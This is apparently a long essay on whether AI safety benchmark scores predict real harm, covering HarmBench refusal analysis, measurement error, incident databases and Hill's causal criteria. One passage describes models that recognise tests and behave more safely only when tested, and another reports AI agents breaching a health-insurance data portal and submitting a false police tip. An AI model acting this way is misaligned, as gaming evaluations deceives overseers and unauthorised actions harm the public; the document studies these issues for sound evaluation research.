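A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is a good candidate for a safety concept that is a single trait, since developers train for it directly. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for this trait in HELM Safety, a Stanford collection of safety benchmarks in which a high score means safe. Four of its datasets seemed relevant. In three of them, models passed 92% to 94% of prompts on average, and almost every model passed almost every prompt, so there was too little variation to analyse. That left HarmBench, with 81 models and 398 usable prompts.

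Stewart and colleagues used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its basic form, each model has a level of the trait, θ, and each prompt has a difficulty, b, and a sharpness, a, which is how well it separates strong models from weak ones:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

If there is only one trait, one θ per model should be enough to predict which prompts that model passes. The researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted versions with different numbers of traits to the rest, and used them to predict the hidden results. The best one-trait version had an average error (log-loss) of 0.322, equivalent to giving the actual result a probability of about 72%. A version with separate traits for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text had an error of 0.258, or about 77%. A version with seven traits, one for each subject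 area, was hardly better than the three-trait version.

The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training. When they removed the copyright prompts, two traits still predicted better than one, but only slightly (an error of 0.278 against 0.293). A single trait therefore seems to be a tolerable approximation for dangerous requests, but a poor one for the full HarmBench score, which includes the copyright prompts.

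The combined score can also mislead people who compare companies. OpenAI's models differed from Anthropic's on 13 individual prompts, even when their estimated overall tendency to refuse was the same. When the researchers matched models on their tendency to refuse direct, contextual and copyright requests separately, only one such prompt remained. They caution that this closer matching may have hidden some real differences between the companies. Two language models judged all the answers, so the data also contain their biases.

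### How noise weakens an association

The effect of unreliability on a validation study follows from the definition. Call the true score X and the true amount of harm Y. A study observes x = X + e and y = Y + f, where e and f are errors. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they add nothing to the covariance, the part of the calculation that records how far two things move together:

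cov(x, y) = cov(X, Y).

They do add to the variances. By the definition of reliability, var(x) = var(X) / reliability of x, and the same holds for y. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so

observed r = true r × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome).

The psychologist Charles Spearman published this result, known as attenuation, in 1904. Suppose the true correlation between a misbehaviour rate and harm is 0.8, the score has a reliability of 0.6 and the incident record has a reliability of 0.3. The observed correlation would be 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.3), or about 0.34. Observed scores would then account for only about 12% of the variation in recorded incidents, even though true scores would account for 64% of the variation in harm.

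*A standard for test reliability in group research* points out that a larger sample can make up for some of this, because it makes weak correlations detectable. For an 80% chance of detecting the association at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 10 assistants if the correlation is 0.8. If the correlation is 0.34, it needs about 66, and few markets have that many comparable assistants.

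Researchers can also reverse the formula and divide the observed correlation by 0.42 to recover 0.8, but they need to know the reliabilities to do this. Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined safety score from six models and four benchmarks at 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the incident record's reliability is 0.3, the observed correlation could be anything from 0 to 0.41 across that interval. The corrected correlation can also exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation.

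The reliability estimate also has to account for the relevant sources of error. Running the same prompts through the same scorer twice may give a reliability near 1, but that estimate leaves out the variation Khan and Hadfield-Menell found when they changed the scorer.

### Errors that the formula cannot correct

Attenuation always pulls a correlation towards zero, so it is tempting to assume that measurement error can only hide an association. That is true only if the errors are independent. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, show what happens when both measurements share an error. If the shared error has half the variance of the true values and there is no other error,

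observed r = (true r + 0.5) / 1.5.

A true correlation of 0 could appear as 0.33, and a true correlation of −0.2 as +0.2, if the same language model graded the benchmark and decided which user complaints counted as incidents. If it were lenient towards one company's polite style, that company would get both a lower misbehaviour rate and fewer recorded incidents.

Errors can also differ systematically between systems. The main example is a model that recognises a test and behaves differently in it. Suppose assistant A goes along with 10% of harmful requests in real use and assistant B with 15%. A never recognises a test, so its measured rate is 10%. B recognises 60% of the test prompts and refuses all of those, so its measured rate is 0.4 × 15% = 6%. B therefore looks safer than A, although it goes along with more harmful requests in real use. Repeating the test gives the same wrong order,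 so the test appears highly reliable. If every assistant recognised 60% of the prompts and refused all of those, the measured rates would all shrink in proportion and their correlation with harm would not change.

Models differ in how well they recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to identify which were tests. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The safety scores of old and new models may therefore contain different errors, which would affect any study that compares them. *EvalDetectBench* measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they notice unprompted or act on it.

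The evidence that models act on a suspicion of being tested is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its written reasoning suggested it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. But the dangers may simply have been more obvious in the episodes where it seemed to suspect a test. In one episode, a model reasoned that the "correct" behaviour might be to refuse, then carried out the dangerous instruction anyway.

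Experiments that manipulate a model's suspicion that it is being tested are more informative, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises several. In one, reasoning about being tested made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. Another, on open-weight reasoning models, found little effect. In a third, training models on documents about how evaluations are designed made them score as safer even though they never mentioned a test. Counting how often a model mentions a test therefore can't show how large the error in its safety score is. The direction of the error is also uncertain, because Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse if it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to make tests resemble real use, where models show signs of suspecting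 a test far less often.

### Narrow scores

A defender of benchmarks can accept most of this and reply that a score doesn't have to measure "safety" to be useful. If a test of how a model handles fraud requests predicts fraud, a bank can use it even if it doesn't measure privacy risks. Desai and colleagues warn against treating weak correlations as proof of bad measurement. They mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up scores for five signs, including heartbeat and breathing, that need not rise and fall together.

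This reply is enough to defend the predictive claim, but anyone defending the common-cause claim must also identify the shared property. Some narrow scores are promising even for the common-cause claim. Over-refusal benchmarks measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, and in Desai and colleagues' data one of them, OR-Bench, agreed much better with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any group of capability benchmarks. It would be reasonable to test whether OR-Bench scores predict complaints from users whose harmless requests an assistant refused.

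Researchers have to choose the score before they see the results. If they tested 39 safety benchmarks against one kind of incident, about two would pass a 5% significance test by chance even if none were related to harm. Testing against several kinds of incident would produce more of these chance results. A researcher who expects a fraud benchmark to predict fraud should specify the prompts, the scorer and which incidents count before looking at the data. Counting only fraud incidents also shrinks an already small set of records.

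## What incident records miss and how few incidents there are

In mid-November 2026, the newest entry in the AI Incident Database was number 1828. Two weeks later, a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed about 19,533 "incidents & hazards". The OECD's collection is more than ten times as large, though both rely mainly on published reports. Anyone testing a risk score against real harm has to start from records like these.

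### How the collections work

The AI Incident Database covers harms and near harms. The public submits reports, and human editors decide which to admit. According to its history page, the database should be treated as representative of "public incidents" rather than of everything known in the industry. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, states that the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, after staying below 100 a year until 2022. The report describes the database's records as higher in quality than automated ones, but slower to appear and skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases.

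The count also depends on what the editors choose to look for. Between May and July 2026 they added 148 entries, and at least 15 were about Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), who edits the database, explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that the Kosovo entries came from searching the local press, and then working backwards in time, after reports of AI-generated videos around an election. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place or involves a particular company.

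The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automatic process in which a news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events, and language models sort the events about AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. In September 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included a warning about AI from China's spy chief and a United Nations official's call for regulation, neither of which hurt or nearly hurt anybody.

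The monitor can also count one event several times, because articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

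A third resource, the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses a language model to label the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, type and severity, so it adds no new cases. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the experts' final verdict at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but the experts' low agreement makes this a weak test. A researcher who wants to give a death more weight than an insult needs severity ratings, which would add this noise to the outcome measure. MIT asks users to treat trends in the tracker as indicative and to check them by other means.

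### What a count is made of

The number of incidents to expect in a record is a product of three factors:

recorded incidents = true rate × amount of use × probability of being recorded.

The four invented assistants below would all have 30 recorded incidents.

| Assistant | Incidents per million conversations | Conversations | Share of incidents recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
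| A | 3 | 100 million | 10% | 30 |
| B | 30 | 10 million | 10% | 30 |
| C | 3 | 1 billion | 1% | 30 |
| D | 0.3 | 100 million | 100% | 30 |

B is a hundred times as dangerous per conversation as D, but the incident count doesn't show this. Knowing how much people use each assistant helps only in part. A and D have the same number of conversations and recorded incidents, so their recorded rates are equal, although A's true rate is ten times D's. Telling them apart requires knowing what share of each assistant's incidents goes unrecorded.

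Growth in AI use or more diligent editors could have produced the whole 55% rise in recorded incidents, from 233 to 362. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used.

### Driverless cars in California

Incidents are much better documented for one kind of AI system, driverless cars. California requires every company that tests them on its public roads to report each collision within ten days and its driverless mileage every year, with penalties for companies that don't. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these reports to check how much can be learned from the AI Incident Database's press-based record alone.

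The press record contained 75 driverless-car incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, and 57% of the months had none. The comparison runs from January 2019 to February 2025. Abraham and colleagues count this as 85 months, but those dates span only 74. The press record never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the official record had up to 22 collisions.

The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.123). Since slow press coverage might have hidden a closer relation, Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series against the other by up to six months in each direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the press two months behind, and no shift produced a statistically significant correlation.

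They also sorted every month into one of six phases modelled on the stages of an epidemic, such as "rapid expansion". The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, where chance would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

Some of this disagreement comes from the method, which assigns every month without press reports to the phase "no evidenced occurrence". No month in the official record falls in that phase, so 54% of the months could not have matched. In the remaining months, the records agreed about a third of the time, compared with about a fifth by chance. That agreement is better than κ implies but still poor. A search for sudden shifts in the counts found three in the press record and five in the official one, and only two coincided.

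Small numbers could explain much of why the correlation is only 0.123, even if journalists don't pick unrepresentative crashes. Suppose official collisions average 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and the press reports one in twenty, chosen at random. The expected correlation between the two counts would be only about 0.34, because whether a month has no press reports or one is mostly luck. The 95% confidence interval around the observed correlation, roughly −0.09 to 0.33, nearly reaches that figure. The two records also differ in scope, since the press record includes Teslas with a human at the wheel and some crashes in other states.

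Abraham and colleagues then divided the number of press-reported incidents by the miles driven from December 2020 to November 2024. The number of incidents stayed flat, and they describe the rate per million miles as declining. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also compatible with no change.

They conclude that no statistical procedure can recover the phases from press reports alone, and that expert panels should declare them, much as public-health agencies declare the stages of an epidemic. Somebody will make such declarations anyway. A blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* reported this as a study's finding.

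To show what a panel could do, Abraham and colleagues excluded the Tesla reports, read the rest and picked out three turning points. These were the first recorded collision of a Waymo car in California in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise by June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Two of the three match important shifts in the official record. This is encouraging, but they already knew the industry's history, so the exercise was not a blind test of a panel.

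Abraham and colleagues also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that the number of incidents follows the number of miles driven. This is sensible for working out when a technology spread, and they accept that they identified changes in deployment rather than in risk. But it doesn't help to test a risk score, because the test must show whether danger per mile differs between systems, and a panel analysis can't show that if we assume the danger stays the same.

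### Estimates from partial sources

Mengesha and colleagues try to estimate the harm and the amount of use separately. They begin with a precise question that names who is at risk, what gives the harm an opportunity to occur, which event to count and over what period. Then they look for the best available evidence, in four tiers:

1. direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash reports
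2. an estimate combined from several partial sources
3. a plausible range from experts
4. no estimate at all, if the range spans more than a factor of a hundred or the experts cannot agree.

We can be only as confident in the result as we are in the weaker of the two estimates. The number of harms recorded in an incident database is mostly useful as a minimum for the true number.

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They count the replies that encourage it or fail to discourage it. Nobody publishes that number, so they worked in the second tier. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to all chatbots, whose weekly American users they estimated at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They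 then used OpenAI's grades for its own models to estimate that 60% of replies in such conversations were undesired until July 2025, 20% in the next two months and 8% after that.

This gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024, with 2.4 million undesired replies, and 12 million in 2025, with 4 million undesired replies. The number of undesired replies rose by a factor of 1.7, but the share of conversations with an undesired reply fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". When they allowed for errors of a size they judged plausible, the pattern was still mitigating in 59% of simulations, could not be classified in 32%, and showed the danger per conversation rising in 10%.

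However, this estimate can't validate a safety score, because nobody observed how many of the undesired replies hurt someone. The harm estimate is in effect OpenAI's own misbehaviour rate multiplied by the amount of use, so comparing OpenAI's safety scores with it would mean comparing the scores with themselves.

The fourth tier may be the most useful part of the method. Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams and concluded that neither could be classified, because attackers do not disclose how many attacks they attempt and failed attacks go unreported.

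### Incidents that surface late

The driverless-car incidents took 170 days on average to reach the database, but some cases take far longer. In mid-2026, Atherton's team added an entry for a wrongful arrest from June 2021, in which police in Maryland had allegedly relied on facial recognition.

AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision, can do damage that neither their operator nor the victim notices. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable (*After Anthropic's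 Claude AI submits a false tip*, Fortune, 2026).

Epoch AI, a research group, discovered its incident much more quickly. In late October, a testing company's agents attempted to exploit its website and interacted with its staff. By mid-November, Epoch AI had published a report, which became entry 1828. It had the people and expertise to spot what was happening.

Incidents take time to surface, so newly released systems can look safer than they are. Suppose two assistants cause incidents at the same monthly rate, and every incident takes 170 days, or 5.6 months, to surface. The records will include 77% of the incidents so far for an assistant released 24 months ago, but only 7% for one released 6 months ago. The newer assistant's recorded monthly rate will be less than a tenth of the older one's. If newer assistants also have better safety scores, the scores will seem to predict incidents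 even if they are worthless. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the same period after each release, such as the first six months, and waiting at least another year before counting the incidents.

### Duties to report

If companies had to report incidents, the count would depend less on journalists. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce it started a year later. The Act also requires serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be reported to national authorities. That duty was originally due to start in August 2026, but researchers can't count on having those reports soon, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed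 postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Mengesha and colleagues note that it covers only a few companies and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists China and South Korea as also having reporting mandates.

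Under these laws, which set fixed definitions and deadlines, regulators will learn of some incidents that would never have reached the press. Outside researchers will gain less because, according to Mengesha and colleagues, European reports go to different authorities that have no mandate to pool or publish them, and California's law does not require public disclosure either. California's driverless-car rules are much more useful for research because companies must also report their mileage, which shows how much the cars are used.

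Companies will also report only what the definition covers. Wei and Heim describe American state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from notification. Companies then failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was stolen too. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A new reporting duty also changes how likely an incident is to be recorded, so a jump in recorded incidents in the year it starts is weak evidence of greater danger.

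### How many incidents a comparison needs

Even if we had a record of every incident and knew how much each system was used, there might be too few incidents to compare the systems.

A company might report that its assistant has had no serious incidents in a million conversations. If each conversation has the same small probability p of a serious incident, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). The company can therefore rule out a rate above 3 per million with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 2 per million. If only a tenth of serious incidents are detected, the limit rises to 30 per million.

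Comparing two assistants takes more data. Suppose people use both equally. If they are equally dangerous, each should have half of the incidents, whereas if one is twice as dangerous it should have two-thirds. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level (two-sided), the total number of incidents has to be about

((1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) / (2/3 − 1/2))² ≈ 68.

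The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The same calculation for other rate ratios gives:

| True rate ratio | Incidents needed in total |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 194 |
| 2 | 68 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 10 | 9 |

In the British doctors study, 84 lung-cancer deaths were enough to show a link with smoking because heavy smokers died of the disease at more than 20 times the rate of nonsmokers. Nobody has shown a difference in harm nearly that large between AI systems with good and bad safety scores.

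Of the 148 entries that Atherton describes, 11 concern chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice. At that rate, collecting 68 such entries would take more than a year and a half, even if all of them involved the two assistants being compared. At least eight of the 11 involve ChatGPT or the OpenAI model behind it, leaving at most three for all other chatbots combined. ChatGPT's share may simply reflect how many people use it.

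A researcher could correlate scores with incident rates across many models. With 12 models, the correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and the true correlation has to be about 0.73 for an 80% chance of a significant result. Scores and incident records are unreliable, which makes an observed correlation that large unlikely.

Twelve models are also rarely twelve independent cases. Models from one developer share training data, safety staff and often customers. A standard approximation for the effective number of independent cases is

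n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of models, m is the number per developer and ρ is how similar models from one developer are, from 0 to 1. If four developers have three models each and ρ is 0.5, the 12 models are worth about 6, and the correlation has to exceed 0.81. Adding another version of a model that is already in the study hardly helps.

### Waymo's miles

Driverless cars show how long it takes to collect enough data about a rare harm. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND started from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 3/1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that average.

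*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reported that Waymo, Google's sister company, had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, nearly the distance needed. But 275 million miles would be enough only if there were no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another car. The Waymo was hardly to blame, but the American average includes every death, whoever is at fault. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. If the death rate matched the human average, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, more than thirty times what Waymo has driven.

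Injuries are a better outcome to study than deaths at this stage. The RAND report put them at 77 per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and chance could not plausibly explain a difference that large over so many miles. But the result depends on which human drivers the company chose as comparable, and the latest version of the software drove only some of the miles.

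Even so, Waymo's crash record is the kind of outcome evidence that AI assistants lack. It shows that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do, but it can't validate a risk score, because that requires comparing several systems with different scores.

### Near misses

Near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, are far more common than harmful events. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, and a separate estimate that near misses can outnumber harmful events by up to 300 to one. At that ratio, two assistants with one injury between them would have about 300 near misses, several times the 68 events needed to detect a doubled rate.

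Near misses can replace injuries in a comparison of systems only if the same proportion of dangerous mistakes cause harm in every system. Suppose one company's staff check every payment its agent proposes, and one dangerous mistake in 300 costs a customer money. Another company's agent pays without a check, and one dangerous mistake in 30 costs a customer money. If both agents make the same number of dangerous mistakes, the second will cause ten times as many losses.

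Near misses are a fairly convincing substitute for actual harm when the AI is driving a car. Atherton's list includes a Zoox driverless taxi that crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic. The same error a few seconds earlier or later could have caused a collision. The substitute is less convincing for chatbots, because the obvious near miss is a harmful answer that the user ignores, which is close to what a benchmark already measures. If a benchmark predicted such answers, that would be useful evidence that laboratory behaviour carries over to real use, but it wouldn't show how often the answers hurt people.

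Near misses are even easier to leave unreported than injuries. The best-known system for collecting them is the American Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs it and removes the names of the people who report. When American railways copied the system, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much more willing to join, because their industry is so competitive. Under a voluntary system, a company may have the most near misses on file only because it reports them more honestly than others do.

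### Disasters without precedent

Some people use risk scores to judge the chance of a catastrophe, such as an AI system helping someone start a pandemic. Incident records provide very little evidence about events that have never happened. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so chatbots have been in mass use for about four years. By the rule of three, four years without a given kind of catastrophe rule out only rates above 3/4 a year, or one every 16 months. Hardly anyone expects catastrophes that often, and a much lower rate would still be alarming.

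Counting conversations instead of years does not give a far stronger result, even though billions of conversations have passed without a catastrophe, because the rule of three requires independent trials. Millions of people use the same model, so a single flaw could affect all of them in the same week, and the conversations from before anyone triggered the flaw would be no evidence against it. Next year's models will also have new capabilities.

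Abraham and colleagues suggest that less serious incidents may precede every serious one, in which case acting on them could prevent the worst ones. This is a good reason to investigate small incidents, but we can't use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, because nobody knows how many small incidents there are for each catastrophe until some catastrophes have occurred. A catastrophe may also happen without any small incidents first.

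## Hill's nine viewpoints applied to a risk score

Suppose researchers collect enough incidents and find that assistants with worse safety scores have higher incident rates. They would still have to decide whether the property the score is meant to measure causes the harm. Hill discussed how to make such decisions in a lecture on 14 January 1965, at the first meeting of a group of British doctors who studied workplace hazards.

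In *The Environment and Disease*, Hill (1965) started from an association that was already clear and too large to attribute to chance. He asked the practical question of whether changing the suspected cause would change how often the harm occurred. For a risk score, this is the intervention claim. He described nine "viewpoints" for examining an association before calling it causal: strength, consistency, specificity, temporality, gradient, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy.

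Hill offered his nine viewpoints, often called the Bradford Hill criteria, to help people judge whether some other explanation fitted the facts as well as cause and effect did, or better. He didn't think of them as tests that an association could pass or fail. He said that none of them could settle the matter in either direction and that none was indispensable.

On a benchmark such as HarmBench, a high misbehaviour rate indicates danger. The suspected cause is the assistant's readiness to comply with harmful requests, not the score that measures it. The outcome is the number of incidents per million conversations.

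### Strength

Hill listed the strength of the association first. Early in the twentieth century, chimney sweeps died of scrotal cancer at about 200 times the rate of workers with no special exposure to tar or mineral oil, and it is hard to think of anything else about sweeps that could explain so large a ratio. Smokers died of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers. Hill saw good evidence that smoking was a cause, but admitted that this smaller difference was much easier than the sweeps' to explain by something else, such as diet or lack of exercise.

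The American statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues gave this reasoning a mathematical form in 1959, in reply to Fisher. Suppose the exposure is harmless and a hidden trait produces the whole association. Call the share of exposed people with the trait p₁, the share of unexposed people with it p₀, and the number by which the trait multiplies the rate of harm g. The observed rate ratio is then

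RR = (1 + (g − 1)p₁) / (1 + (g − 1)p₀).

This ratio cannot exceed p₁/p₀ or g. A trait that explains away a ratio of 9 must therefore be at least nine times as common among the exposed as among the unexposed, and must multiply the rate of harm by at least nine.

A trait that exactly met both minimums would still fall well short. If r stands for p₁/p₀, the observed ratio is largest when every exposed person has the trait, so

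RR ≤ r × g / (r + g − 1).

With r and g both at 9, the largest possible ratio is 81/17, or 4.8. In 2017 the statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed reporting the value that r and g would both have to reach if they were equal. They called it the E-value:

E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

The E-value is 3.4 for a risk ratio of 2 and 17.5 for a ratio of 9. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) calculates an E-value of 20.9 for the American study of 187,783 men, where the lung-cancer ratio was 10.7 (95% confidence interval 8.0 to 14.4). Even the lower end of the interval gives an E-value of 15.5.

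Suppose assistants with high misbehaviour rates have twice the incident rate of the others. The E-value is 3.4, but a confounder more strongly associated with the score could explain the doubling with a weaker effect on incidents. For example, if every poor scorer came from a company that didn't monitor accounts for abuse, and such companies were six times as common among poor scorers as among good ones, the lack of monitoring would only need to multiply incidents by 2.5. With 68 incidents split 45 to 23 between two equally used groups, the confidence interval for the rate ratio would run from 1.2 to 3.2, and the E-value for its lower end would be only 1.65.

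Epidemiologists now report E-values routinely, but critics often object that the number adds nothing because it is calculated from the risk ratio alone. *A First Course in Causal Inference* accepts that this is partly true, but replies that the E-value has its own meaning: how strong a confounder would need to be to explain away the association. It is harder to judge what counts as a large E-value, because the confounder is unobserved. The answer also depends on what the researchers have already adjusted for, so E-values from different studies aren't comparable. The textbook suggests comparing the E-value with the strength of the measured confounders, but says this comparison lacks a known formal justification.

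Confounding is a worse problem for AI. The textbook describes an E-value of 1.94, from data on premature births among older mothers, as fairly large for epidemiology. But a famous assistant's incidents may be ten times as likely to be recorded as an obscure one's. Fame could then explain a doubled rate of recorded incidents among poor scorers if famous assistants were only 2.25 times as common among them as among good scorers. The E-value also addresses only confounding, so it would not reveal bias from using the same language model to grade the benchmark and select the incidents.

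A weak association can still be causal. Rothman and Greenland (2005) explain in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* that the strength of an effect depends on what other causes are present in the population. Suppose a flaw in an assistant adds 8 incidents per million conversations to a background rate of 2 when the general public uses it. The rate with the flaw is then 5 times the rate without it. In an office where a tenth as many people ask for anything harmful, the same flaw adds 0.8 to the same background rate, and the ratio is 1.4.

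### Consistency

Hill next asked whether different people had found the association in different places and circumstances and at different times. By 1964, 29 retrospective and 7 prospective studies had linked smoking with lung cancer. Hill inferred that the same error was unlikely to have affected them all.

Hill also described an error that repeating a study would never reveal. In his example, researchers ask patients admitted for an ulcer operation about recent domestic crises, and use patients admitted for a hernia operation as controls. A man whose wife has just left him can put off a hernia repair, but not treatment for a perforated ulcer. Every repeat of the study would therefore find more crises among the ulcer patients, even if crises never caused an ulcer.

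Beta carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, shows how far such agreement can mislead. By the 1980s, studies in several countries had found less lung cancer among people who ate more of it or had more of it in their blood. Some studies looked back and others followed people forward, a variety of methods that Hill valued. There were also plausible mechanisms for a protective effect. In 1981, Richard Peto, Doll and two colleagues pointed out that controlled trials could test whether the effect was real.

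In a Finnish trial published in 1994, 29,133 male smokers took beta carotene, vitamin E, both or a placebo. Those who took beta carotene developed 18% more lung cancer than those who did not. An American trial gave beta carotene with vitamin A to smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers, and stopped early in 1996 after lung cancer was 28% more common in the treated group. A third trial, in 22,071 American doctors, most of whom didn't smoke, found neither benefit nor harm after 12 years.

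In all the observational studies, people chose their own diets. People who eat a lot of vegetables also tend to smoke less, and vegetables contain many substances besides the one in the pills. Using a prospective design instead of a retrospective one does not remove these differences. The trials tested high-dose pills rather than a change in diet, so the earlier studies may still have been right about vegetables. But nobody could have predicted the effect of the pills from the agreement among those studies.

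AI researchers could easily repeat this mistake with less variety. Suppose ten groups each compare HarmBench scores with entries in the AI Incident Database. If journalists cover some companies more closely than others, all ten groups inherit the distortion. Suppose the shared error has variance τ² and each study's own error has variance σ². The error in the average of k studies then has variance

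τ² + σ²/k.

Additional studies reduce only the errors that differ between studies. If the groups use the same models, scores and incidents, their errors will hardly differ, and ten agreeing papers will provide about as much evidence as one. Agreement would mean more if one group used HarmBench and press reports while another used a different benchmark, a stricter scorer and banks' records of fraud. Even then, both results might reflect the care taken by the company using the assistant rather than the safety of the assistant itself. Rothman and Greenland conclude that consistency can rule out only those explanations that vary from study to study.

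Inconsistent results are not strong evidence against a cause either. Blood transfusions cause HIV infection only when the blood contains the virus, and a model's readiness to comply with harmful requests can hurt people only where somebody makes such requests. Researchers also mistake differences in statistical significance for inconsistent results. If the two groups being compared have equal use, a study with 24 incidents split 16 to 8 and one with 120 split 80 to 40 both find a ratio of 2, but only the larger study's result is statistically significant. Hill complained that people far too often read "no significant difference" as "no difference".

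### Specificity

Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of about 1,000 workers and pensioners of a nickel refinery in South Wales died of lung cancer, when only one such death was expected based on national death rates. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when fewer than one was expected. Deaths from other cancers and from all other causes were close to the expected numbers. Poverty or bad record-keeping would probably have affected other causes of death too, so Hill regarded this narrow pattern as a strong argument that something in the refinery caused the cancers.

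If a risk score measures how readily a model helps with fraud, worse scores should go with more fraud, but not with more complaints about wrong doses of medicine. If models with poor scores had more incidents of every kind, the company's carelessness or the model's fame would explain the pattern just as well.

But real causes often have many effects. Milk once spread scarlet fever, diphtheria, tuberculosis and typhoid, and Hill warned that anyone who insisted on specificity before the discovery of bacteria would have wrongly ruled out milk as a cause. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's rankings, models that help with fraud also tend to help with other harms, so a real cause might raise several kinds of incident at once.

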